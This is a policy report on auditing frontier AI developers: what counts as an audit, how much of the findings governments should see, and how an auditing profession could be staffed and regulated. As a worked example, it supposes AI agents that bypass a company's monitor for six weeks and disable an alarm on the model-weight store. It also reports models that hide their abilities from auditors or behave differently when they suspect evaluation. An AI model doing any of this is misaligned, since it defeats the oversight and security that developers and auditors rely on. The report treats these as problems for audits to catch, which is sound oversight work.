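The Illinois audit, both FRONTIER Act checks and the Article 37 audit are all audits, because each ends in a conclusion about whether the company met a criterion. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers make claims that an auditor could check, but nobody has to check them. Outside testing under the EU Code is evaluation, because the evaluators don't have to conclude whether the developer met a standard. New York City's "bias audit" is a measurement rather than an audit, because no result counts as a failure.

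The Illinois audit could still be superficial, because the act doesn't specify a level of assurance. An auditor might conclude that a developer has "substantially complied" after a few weeks of reading its documents, which would provide no more assurance than the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels. The act does require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial accounts, but nobody has yet agreed on any for the safety of frontier AI, and the first Illinois audits are a little over a year away.

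## Whether government auditors should see what the public does not

From 2028, Illinois officials will get the same redacted audit reports as the public, while the FRONTIER Act would give federal officials the full text of some reports. The difference matters because an audit can reveal information that would be dangerous to publish but that someone outside the company should know.

### Four degrees of access

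A government could receive only the auditor's conclusion, direct access to the developer's models and staff, or something in between. The table applies four levels of access to the earlier example of a monitor that missed a million requests.

| What officials receive | What they would learn | What they could do with it | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's conclusion | The controls worked, with one material exception | Ask the company about the exception | Little beyond embarrassment |
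| The full report | Which research group bypassed the monitor, and for how long | Demand a fix or open an investigation | The gap, perhaps before the company closes it |
| The underlying evidence | The logs, usage counts and interview notes | Check the auditor's work, or prove a violation in court | Unreleased research and customers' data |
| Direct access to models and staff | Why the group did it, and what its agents could have done | Run their own tests and ask their own questions | Possibly the model, if officials hold a copy |

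Deeper access isn't always more useful. An official who could query the model for a month would still miss the gap in the monitor without seeing the usage counts, and reading every log wouldn't show whether the model's advice on making a nerve agent would work.

### How banks, drug makers and nuclear sites share secrets

Government examiners work with large American banks all year, some of them in the banks' offices. They can read a bank's records and question its staff. They rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) and list the problems it must fix. The ratings and reports are "confidential supervisory information", which legally belongs to the examiners' agency, so even the bank may not publish its own rating. An examiner who discloses an examination report can go to prison for up to a year.

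In 2014 Rohit Bansal, who had left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to theft of government property, and Goldman paid about $86 million in penalties. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows a different problem with secrecy. Examiners had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Depositors couldn't know this because the findings were confidential, and the examiners hadn't forced the bank to act.

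To get a new drug approved in the US, a company gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its manufacturing process and the data on each patient in its trials. The public sees the label and edited versions of the FDA's reviews. An official who reveals a trade secret can get up to a year in prison. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, was sentenced to five years in 2012 after making about $3.7 million by trading shares before the agency announced its decisions.

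Secrecy in drug regulation has also kept patients uninformed. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it explains why in a letter to the company, and for decades it kept those letters private. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 of them with what the companies had announced. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did. The agency began publishing many of the letters in 2025.

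Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares its material, and the inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. Other governments mostly see only the agency's conclusions. Under the agency's newer agreements, a site with commercial secrets may cover equipment as long as the inspectors can still check what they need to. The IAEA can dismiss an inspector who leaks, but only a national government could prosecute them.

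In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing missing, while Iraq worked on uranium enrichment for a bomb in undeclared buildings on the same site. Countries that accept an agreement drafted in 1997 let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Officials who saw only the models a developer chose to show them could likewise miss work it had not disclosed.

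Bank examiners and drug reviewers also have leverage that officials dealing with AI lack. A bank needs a charter and a drug needs approval, so the companies have to give officials access.

### What US officials can see now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government networks, runs classified tests on the models, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The access comes with conditions on confidentiality,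 intellectual property and nondisclosure, quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that a mandatory system would have required a statute, and that the order cites none. But ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the ban was on foreigners using Fable 5, but the whole public lost access. The shutdown lasted 19 days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

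On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that although no single step created a licence, the steps together amount to one because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

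The detailed rules for these reviews are secret. Semafor reported that officials finished them around the end of July, briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private. Some in the industry worried that other firms wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Leaks to Axios, relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), indicate that the framework covers closed models but not open ones, and that officials examine the models in secure environments. The developer's own employees reportedly face limits on using a model during the 30 days.

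The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Most of the other records were messages telling developers which partners could have early access. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists basic facts that outsiders still don't know, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments.

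US officials can examine some models directly for a few weeks, but the White House Accord promises the outside auditor's report only to the company's board. Officials could therefore know in detail how well a model can hack without knowing that the company's monitor was off.

The civilian testers at the Commerce Department are in a weak position. Their centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now CAISSI. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials told AP that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that the White House will soften its findings.

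### The cryptographic weaknesses

In recent months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries private.

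Three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

This is a good example of why a company might tell a government something it keeps from the public. Publishing the methods would have helped criminals, and telling nobody would have left the agencies unable to warn people. Telling the agencies privately let them urge network operators to hurry without revealing how the attacks work.

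However, the NSA also reads foreign communications, so a weakness in common encryption is useful to the agency until others fix it. The public warning suggests that the NSA did not plan to keep the weaknesses for its own use. But because the companies have withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the agency knew about the weaknesses before it warned the public.

The NSA had also asked the two companies to pause this research, and to continue it only in small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies appear to be carrying on, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. A company that shares a secret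 with the government may therefore receive requests about how to run its research.

The case is less useful for predicting how companies would report their own failures. These weaknesses were in mathematics that everyone uses, so Anthropic and OpenAI had little to lose by disclosing them. A developer whose agents had disabled a monitor would be reporting a problem with its own systems.

### The British institute

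The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. It has no legal power to require a test and does not decide whether a developer may release a model. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its US counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The UK institute's budget is about eight times its US counterpart's.

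Developers are probably more willing to show their models to a tester that can't punish them, and to discuss problems with it, but a bad result then has no automatic consequence. The institute could also lose pre-release access to American models if the unpublished US framework restricts sharing with foreign governments.

### What government access would add

Only the state can fine a developer or order it to stop using a model, and officials need evidence to do either. Mackenzie Arnold, US policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, argues that companies' voluntary reports have proven insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how developers use their own models.

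The Hugging Face investigation illustrates what officials could gain. OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning the outside investigators could quote in public, and only someone who has also read their private report can judge whether those limits hid anything important.

Officials who see a problem don't always act on it, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, and when the findings are secret, outsiders can't press them to act. Giving officials a fixed deadline to respond, and publishing whether they met it, would reduce this risk.

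Government specialists can also answer questions that private auditors can't. A private auditor can test whether a model will discuss nuclear weapon design, but only people cleared to know real designs can say whether its answers are right. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign hackers want a developer's weights and what methods they use. This argument applies to only a few subjects, though. Checking whether a monitor logged every request doesn't require a clearance, and the NSA has no obvious reason to read a developer's board minutes.

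Officials could also check the work of auditors whom developers pay, as the PCAOB's inspectors do for financial audits. But in the Gujarat pollution experiment, college engineers checked the auditors' work, so a government can organise such checks without its own officials seeing everything.

### What it could cost

Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. If each of 30 officials has a 1% chance per year of leaking something, through malice, carelessness or a hacked laptop, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. With five officials it is about 5%. Governments are also attractive targets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. An office that held the secrets of all six Accord signatories would be a more attractive target than any one developer. Officials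 could avoid most of this risk by reading the material at the developer's offices and taking away only notes.

Companies also worry that rivals or journalists could get their documents through public-records requests. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information and, separately, bank examinations. The government used several exemptions to withhold every page in the Protect Democracy case, which suggests officials are more likely to release too little than too much. Legislators could remove any remaining doubt by adding a specific exemption, as Illinois did.

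The most serious objection at the moment, made by people on both the left and the right, is that officials could use their access for political ends. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February and has tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the June export controls were part of this feud rather than a response to the model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, early access to a model before an election. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can hold up a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including limits on what a model may say.

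The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can penalise an AI company heavily without publishing its reasons. It cites Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House AI task force, who has said the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

Supporters of government access can answer that none of this required a confidential audit report. The Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models with a power it already had, and Anthropic itself argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Clear rules would also leave officials less discretion. De Mooy proposes publishing the capabilities that trigger a review while keeping the test methods classified. Export rules did something similar for decades by publishing the length of the encryption keys they covered.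 The Center for American Progress wants to let courts review any restriction and let Congress override it.

These measures would help a company facing a ban, but they would do much less if an official used a company's embarrassing documents to pressure it in private. A developer already in conflict with the administration therefore has good reason to limit what it hands over.

Officials can also become too close to the companies they oversee. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued before the June order that a review staffed by intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry couldn't be independent. Secrecy makes such closeness harder for outsiders to notice. In October 2024, in an exercise for a programme of the US standards agency NIST, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The report never came out, reportedly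 because officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). If an audit report went only to officials, they could withhold it in the same way. Requiring the auditor to publish a summary by a fixed date would at least let people know that the report exists.

A government may also want a dangerous capability for itself. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before it told Microsoft. After somebody stole the NSA's hacking tools and published them, other hackers used the flaw in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Governments already buy frontier models, and OpenAI has a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems, so withholding pre-release access wouldn't keep the technology from them. But the risk of misuse depends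 a lot on what officials receive. An army could use a working attack on common encryption, but not a report that a monitor missed a million requests.

Finally, companies may look less hard for problems if they have to hand over whatever they find. In *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025), METR accepted that disclosure could discourage developers from discovering risks and leak competitive information, according to the summary in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

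Other industries have found ways to limit this effect. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. Since 2006, US banks have been able to give regulators legally privileged documents without losing the privilege in later lawsuits. AI developers have no equivalent protection, so their lawyers have good reason to advise against sharing.

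### Which audits officials should do themselves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing systems, including those for nuclear plants' cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checking a company's claims was expensive and the information was sensitive. Officials are heavily involved in designing audits of new aircraft and in collecting and judging the evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only oversee the auditors.

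Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most of the work on governance, security and black-box tests to private auditors under public oversight. They think a jurisdiction as large as the US might need hundreds of public staff.

The study by Stein and colleagues describes who does audits today but doesn't measure how well the audits work, so it can't show that the pattern is worth copying. Stein and colleagues want officials to handle sensitive information because it is sensitive, which is one of the four factors, but developers want to keep it from officials for the same reason. The US is also far from having the staff it would need. At $250,000 per person, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

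METR's 2025 paper proposes that developers share more about training and internal models, including models they never release, though not necessarily with the public. Depending on the information, the recipient could be a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. An outside auditor could be that intermediary, and officials could receive more only when they need it.

### Following one finding through four designs

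Suppose an auditor working under the Accord discovers on 14 October 2027 that agents running on an unreleased model have been bypassing the company's monitor for six weeks. One of them has also switched off an alarm on the store of model weights. Nobody at the company had noticed. Managers promise to fix the problem within three months, and the auditor's report is due to go to the board committee on 15 December. Under the Accord's terms, the directors would learn about it, but the government might hear only if the company decided that state law required it to report the incident.

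**The auditor keeps the evidence, and officials may request it.** US financial auditors already have to keep their files for seven years. Officials would receive only the conclusion, so in December they would read that the controls had worked with one material exception, and they could ask for the logs the next day. Few secrets would reach government computers. But officials would learn of the exception two months late, and if the auditor had called it minor, they would have no reason to ask for the logs. Requesting some files at random would help. The auditor would also become a target for hackers, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that small evaluators can struggle with security. The developer could store the files on its own premises instead, if the auditor kept a hash that would reveal any change.

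**The auditor has a duty to alert a regulator.** Britain created such a duty for bank auditors after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991 amid a huge fraud. Until then, bank auditors were allowed to warn the Bank of England without breaching their duty to the client, but they didn't have to. Since 1994 they have had to report certain serious matters, and the law protects them if they act in good faith. The US has a slower version for listed companies. An auditor who finds a material illegal act that managers won't put right must report it to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC that report within one more business day.

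With a 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would know about the disabled alarm by 17 October, if the auditor thought the duty applied. The Act would require an alert only for an imminent catastrophic risk, and an auditor could reasonably decide that this case doesn't qualify while the weights are still in place. It would be easier to apply a list of specific events, such as an AI agent disabling a security control or a monitor failing for more than a week. The list shouldn't be too long, because auditors who fear punishment for staying silent will report everything. US banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023. Audits of six developers would produce far fewer, but dozens of trivial alerts could still distract a small office from an important one, and managers might tell the auditor less.

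**Security-cleared reviewers examine the evidence.** A small team of outside experts with security clearances could read the logs at the developer's offices and compare them with classified intelligence. If an AI agent switched off an alarm, for example, the auditor might assume that it acted by itself, while the reviewers might recognise the methods of a foreign hacking group that was steering it. Vetting takes months, so the government would have to clear the reviewers before an incident. Officials might classify the reviewers' conclusion, in which case the auditor might never learn that the report gave the wrong cause. The government can also withdraw a clearance, as Trump did to several political opponents in 2025, so reviewers who need one to do their job are not fully independent.

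**Legislators would hear about it as well as the executive.** The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Members of both parties would then know about the disabled alarm. An administration would find it harder to ignore the report to protect a company it favoured, and if it wanted to punish a company it disliked, it would have to explain why it had treated others differently. There is a precedent in US drug law, which forbids officials to reveal trade secrets but doesn't let them withhold the information from Congress.

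Developers would have reason to worry about this design, because prosecutors can't charge members of Congress over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A notice that gave only the company, the date and the kind of incident would give legislators enough to ask questions but little to leak.

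The government could combine all four. The auditor would send the regulator a page or two by 17 October. The regulator would call for the logs, and would bring in cleared reviewers only if something pointed to a foreign state. By mid-November, congressional leaders would get a short notice that included what the regulator had done, and the company would publish a summary once the alarm was working again. No official would hold a copy of the weights or read unrelated research. The arrangement would still depend on the regulator treating alerts the same way whether the president likes the company or is fighting it.

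## How an AI auditing profession could be assembled

Six developers are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Anyone can offer to do this work, because no authority yet licenses auditors of frontier AI, examines them or bars those who do poor work. An American accountant who signs a listed company's accounts has passed an exam, holds a state licence, works for a registered firm and follows written standards. They can lose the licence or be sued for careless work. AI auditing has early versions of some of these safeguards and lacks others.

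### How accountants did it

Accountants took about a century to build their profession. Edinburgh's accountants formed a chartered society in 1854. New York passed the first American licensing law in 1896 and held an exam that year, and every state had a similar law by the mid-1920s. In the 1930s, Congress required audits for companies that sell shares to the public. It created the PCAOB, an independent body that inspects auditors, only in 2002.

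Licences didn't stop auditors from missing obvious frauds. In 1938 it emerged that managers at the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $20 million of its $87 million in assets, including stock in Canadian warehouses that did not exist. Price Waterhouse's auditors had followed normal practice, which did not require visits to a client's warehouses. In 1939, 43 years after New York's first licence, the profession began to expect auditors to watch stock counts. A state that licenses AI auditors before anyone has settled what an audit must include could repeat this mistake.

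AI auditors can borrow accountants' rules on independence, evidence and record-keeping, so their profession shouldn't take a century to build. Governments can move quickly once legislators act. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in July 2002, and the board's inspectors were visiting the four largest accounting firms the next year. But AI auditors will have to write their own rules for judging a frontier model, because no older profession has had to do it.

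### Standards for the work

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary code, is the closest thing to a standard for outside reviews of frontier AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators who follow it disclose who they are, what they examined, the limits on their access, any restrictions on publishing and any conflicts of interest. They also choose their own methods and refuse payment that depends on the result. Because SecureBio reported under AEF-1, readers know that it got less time with OpenAI's model than agreed. But these rules mostly concern the terms of the work, so an evaluator can run poor tests and still comply.

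*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer gives one point for each criterion the report satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025 to find where clearer reporting would help readers most. STREAM grades the report, not the person who did the tests, so a developer could probably score quite well by thoroughly describing a mediocre test.

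Government institutes have written guidance for outside evaluators, but it covers the easier work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose suitable public tests, check whether the model has already seen the questions, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample. It leaves out most of what an auditor of a frontier developer would have to do: trying to break a model's safeguards, testing agents, testing how likely a model is to misbehave, studying how much a model helps people do harm, building new tests, and interpreting the results.

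The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by leading developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides outside work into confirming a developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation is the most like an audit. The assessor can re-run the developer's tests, or check whether they measure the right thing and whether the results support the developer's conclusion. An assessor might ask whether a hacking exercise tests real attacks or just puzzle-solving. The paper describes what member companies do or have considered, and does not set requirements. It also excludes "broader AI auditing practices" and concedes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

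ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against that standard, including what their auditors should know. Both are useful for checking whether a company has a working process. But a bank with a chatbot can hold the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a frontier developer, so the certificate is weak evidence that the auditor could recognise a model that hides its abilities.

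### Certificates for people and firms

ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors, has offered a certificate in AI auditing since 2025 to people who already hold an audit qualification. Its multiple-choice exam can show that someone knows the vocabulary and the usual controls. Other certificates are narrower. For example, the startup AURÄI, which launched in Lagos in November, trains and certifies people to operate its own AI agents (Nairametrics, *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI*, 2026).

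An exam for auditors of frontier developers would probably have to resemble an auditing game. Examiners could give each candidate ten models, plant a flaw in about half of them, and ask which ones have it. A candidate who guessed would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right. Examiners could also give candidates a log that omits one research group and see whether they ask for the computers' usage counts.

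Experts might fail too. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, where some models hid their abilities, the auditors classified most of the models wrongly. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce reported in August that frontier models answer a little more cautiously when they think they are talking to an AI developer's employee. An auditor therefore has to know how to pass for an ordinary user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in the same article that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person.

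Examiners could certify auditors to answer particular questions. They could start now with certificates covering logs, access controls and interviews, and offer one for detecting hidden abilities only once someone can earn it. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scheme, with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment.

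The most promising model for accrediting firms comes from AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, says AIUC gave it provisional status, then watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service, before accrediting it. In these audits, the assessor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. Watching a firm work is a better test than reading its application. But AIUC writes the standard, accredits the assessors and does the technical testing, so nobody independent checks AIUC. A firm that can audit a customer-service agent may also lack the expertise to audit a company that trains frontier models.

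From 2029, California will register AI auditors under AB 1405. Applicants must list any certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit their standard procedures. Each audit team must collectively have the necessary knowledge, but the law sets no exam, and the state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

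Britain planned to build the profession more deliberately. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) looked at ways to improve outside checks on AI. The government intended to bring together a group to draft a code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, and to spend £11 million on new assurance methods. These are sensible early steps, but the plan covers all AI, so frontier developers would be a small part of it. It also dates from Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office.

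### Discipline and lawsuits

Today, an evaluator who does careless work risks little except damage to its reputation and not being invited back. Under AB 1405, anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem, and the auditor can't punish its employees for reporting misconduct. The state's accountancy board investigates licensed accountants instead.

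California's other law, SB 813, lets the state suspend the independent verification organisations it designates. Officials must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and "lapses in cybersecurity". The cybersecurity ground could be a problem for evaluators like METR, which disclosed two security near misses in August 2026. If an organisation loses its designation because of an honest disclosure, others have a reason to hide their own near misses, so the state should treat disclosed near misses more leniently than hidden ones.

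Careful auditors may also stay out of the field if they fear being sued. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers, and might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Suppose a firm earns $5 million for an audit and there is a 0.5% chance that a court will hold it responsible for $1 billion of damage. Its expected loss equals its fee. If the law capped its liability at ten times the fee, the expected loss would fall to $250,000, which an insurer might cover. A careless firm could still lose $50 million.

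A cap on auditors' liability leaves victims without full compensation unless someone else pays. Brundage and colleagues want narrow legal protection, available only to auditors who follow good practice, and they warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. Auditors also need protection from the developers. A company could sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, or suspend the accounts of researchers whose tests broke its terms of service. Developers could reduce this risk now by promising in their contracts not to retaliate.

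Legislators have considered protecting developers too. The original version of SB 813 gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis. That would have made a leniently granted certificate very valuable to a developer. Under the final law, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, which seems about right.

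### Who could supply the auditors

Four groups could do the work, and each lacks something important.

| Supplier | Examples | What they bring | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluators | METR, SecureBio | Experience of testing frontier models, including for deception | Staff, steady money, strong security, practice at tracing records |
| Accounting and consulting firms | KPMG, Accenture | Large staffs, audit procedures, insurance, money to lose | People who understand frontier models, and distance from developers who are also partners or clients |
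| Security assessors | Schellman, A-LIGN | Skill at checking access controls and breaking into systems | Ways to judge what a model would do |
| University groups | Researchers in machine learning, statistics and biology | New methods and no commercial contract to protect | Time, secure premises, and careers that reward keeping secrets |

The nonprofits are seriously short of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for independent assessments "unpredictable and insufficient". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes audits but doesn't do them itself. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that at its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5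 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years. Accenture and Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation is about 30 times as much per year. Left to the market, the profession will probably form around large firms that already sell AI.

Consortia could combine the four groups. Brundage told Fortune he imagines "dream teams" of people from an audit firm, a penetration-testing firm (which breaks into systems to find weaknesses), an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. Desai agrees that an audit needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

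To audit the monitor that missed a million requests, for example, the security assessor could look for ways to evade it, and the accountants could compare its log with the usage counts. The nonprofit could plant examples of bad behaviour to see whether the monitor flags them, and an academic statistician could calculate how many planted examples the team needs.

Such a team could easily miss something because each member assumed another was checking it. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, and they cite evidence that financial audits improve when the person in charge has to sign. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role for role. By that rule, a consortium also needs people who have trained large models, and most such people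 work for developers.

### How many auditors six developers need

Brundage and colleagues divide the risks into four areas: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction. Suppose each of the six companies needs three specialists in each area, plus four generalists who trace records, interview staff and write the report. That makes

6 × (4 × 3 + 4) = 96 full-time auditors

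With three specialists in an area, one can be ill or on leave while the other two check each other's work. The figure is illustrative, and rules that protect independence would push it up:

1. **Rotation.** Suppose that after three years with developers, each auditor spends a year away from all of them, training others or rechecking other teams' audits. Filling 96 posts then takes 96 × 4/3 = 128 people.
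2. **Training.** If 20% of the 128 leave each year, the firms must replace about 26 people. If each recruit spends six months learning under supervision, this adds the equivalent of 13.
3. **Cooling-off.** If half of those who leave want to join a developer, and the auditing firm pays them to wait a year, this adds another 13.

The total is about 154, 60% more than the starting figure. The firms could avoid most of the increase by moving auditors directly from one developer to the next, but the auditors would then arrive knowing a rival's recent secrets.

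METR has six people at Anthropic, compared with 16 in this estimate. A team of six could put only one or two people on each risk area, with nobody left to trace records. Bank examiners work in larger teams, but each covers far more employees. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, roughly 40 from the New York Fed and 70 from the agency that supervises national banks. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or about 2,400 per examiner. A developer with 5,000 employees and 16 auditors would have about 310 employees per auditor, so by this measure the estimate is generous.

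The JPMorgan example also shows that having many examiners is not enough. Traders in the bank's London office lost about $6 billion that year on positions the examiners had not properly scrutinised.

Money isn't the main obstacle. AVERI's budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, 154 people would cost about $71 million a year, or $12 million per company. Auditors who could earn more at a developer might cost twice that, but $24 million a year would still be less than 1% of the AI spending that would subject a company to the FRONTIER Act's toughest checks.

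People are much scarcer. Only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI full-time. If there are 300, auditing six companies would take half of them, before any other country or smaller developer hired an auditor. Kahn notes that developers often hire away the few people with the right mix of skills.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the income. But even a large number of academics would fill few posts if they worked part-time. If each gave one day a week, filling a quarter of the 96 posts would take 120 of them, and developers would have to trust all 120 with secrets. AI agents could save more labour by reading logs and transcripts, but skilled people would still have to check their work, as in the Hugging Face investigation.

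### Who would run the profession

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme and, above it, a nonprofit inspector modelled on the PCAOB. The inspector would write standards, accredit auditors, repeat some of their audits with the same access, and fine or expel bad auditors. Governments would give final approval to its standards. Several governments could appoint members of its board so that no single one controls it, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Until legislators create the inspector, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to pay for public assessments of auditors' work, including whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

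The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and the British think tank GovAI, though not all of them endorse every proposal. Jay Clayton chairs the White House AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. He would find the model familiar, because he ran the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, from 2017 to 2020.

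Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different body in a July 2026 essay. It would be US-led and similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA is funded by its members and also requires individual brokers to pass exams. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September to test advanced models before release.

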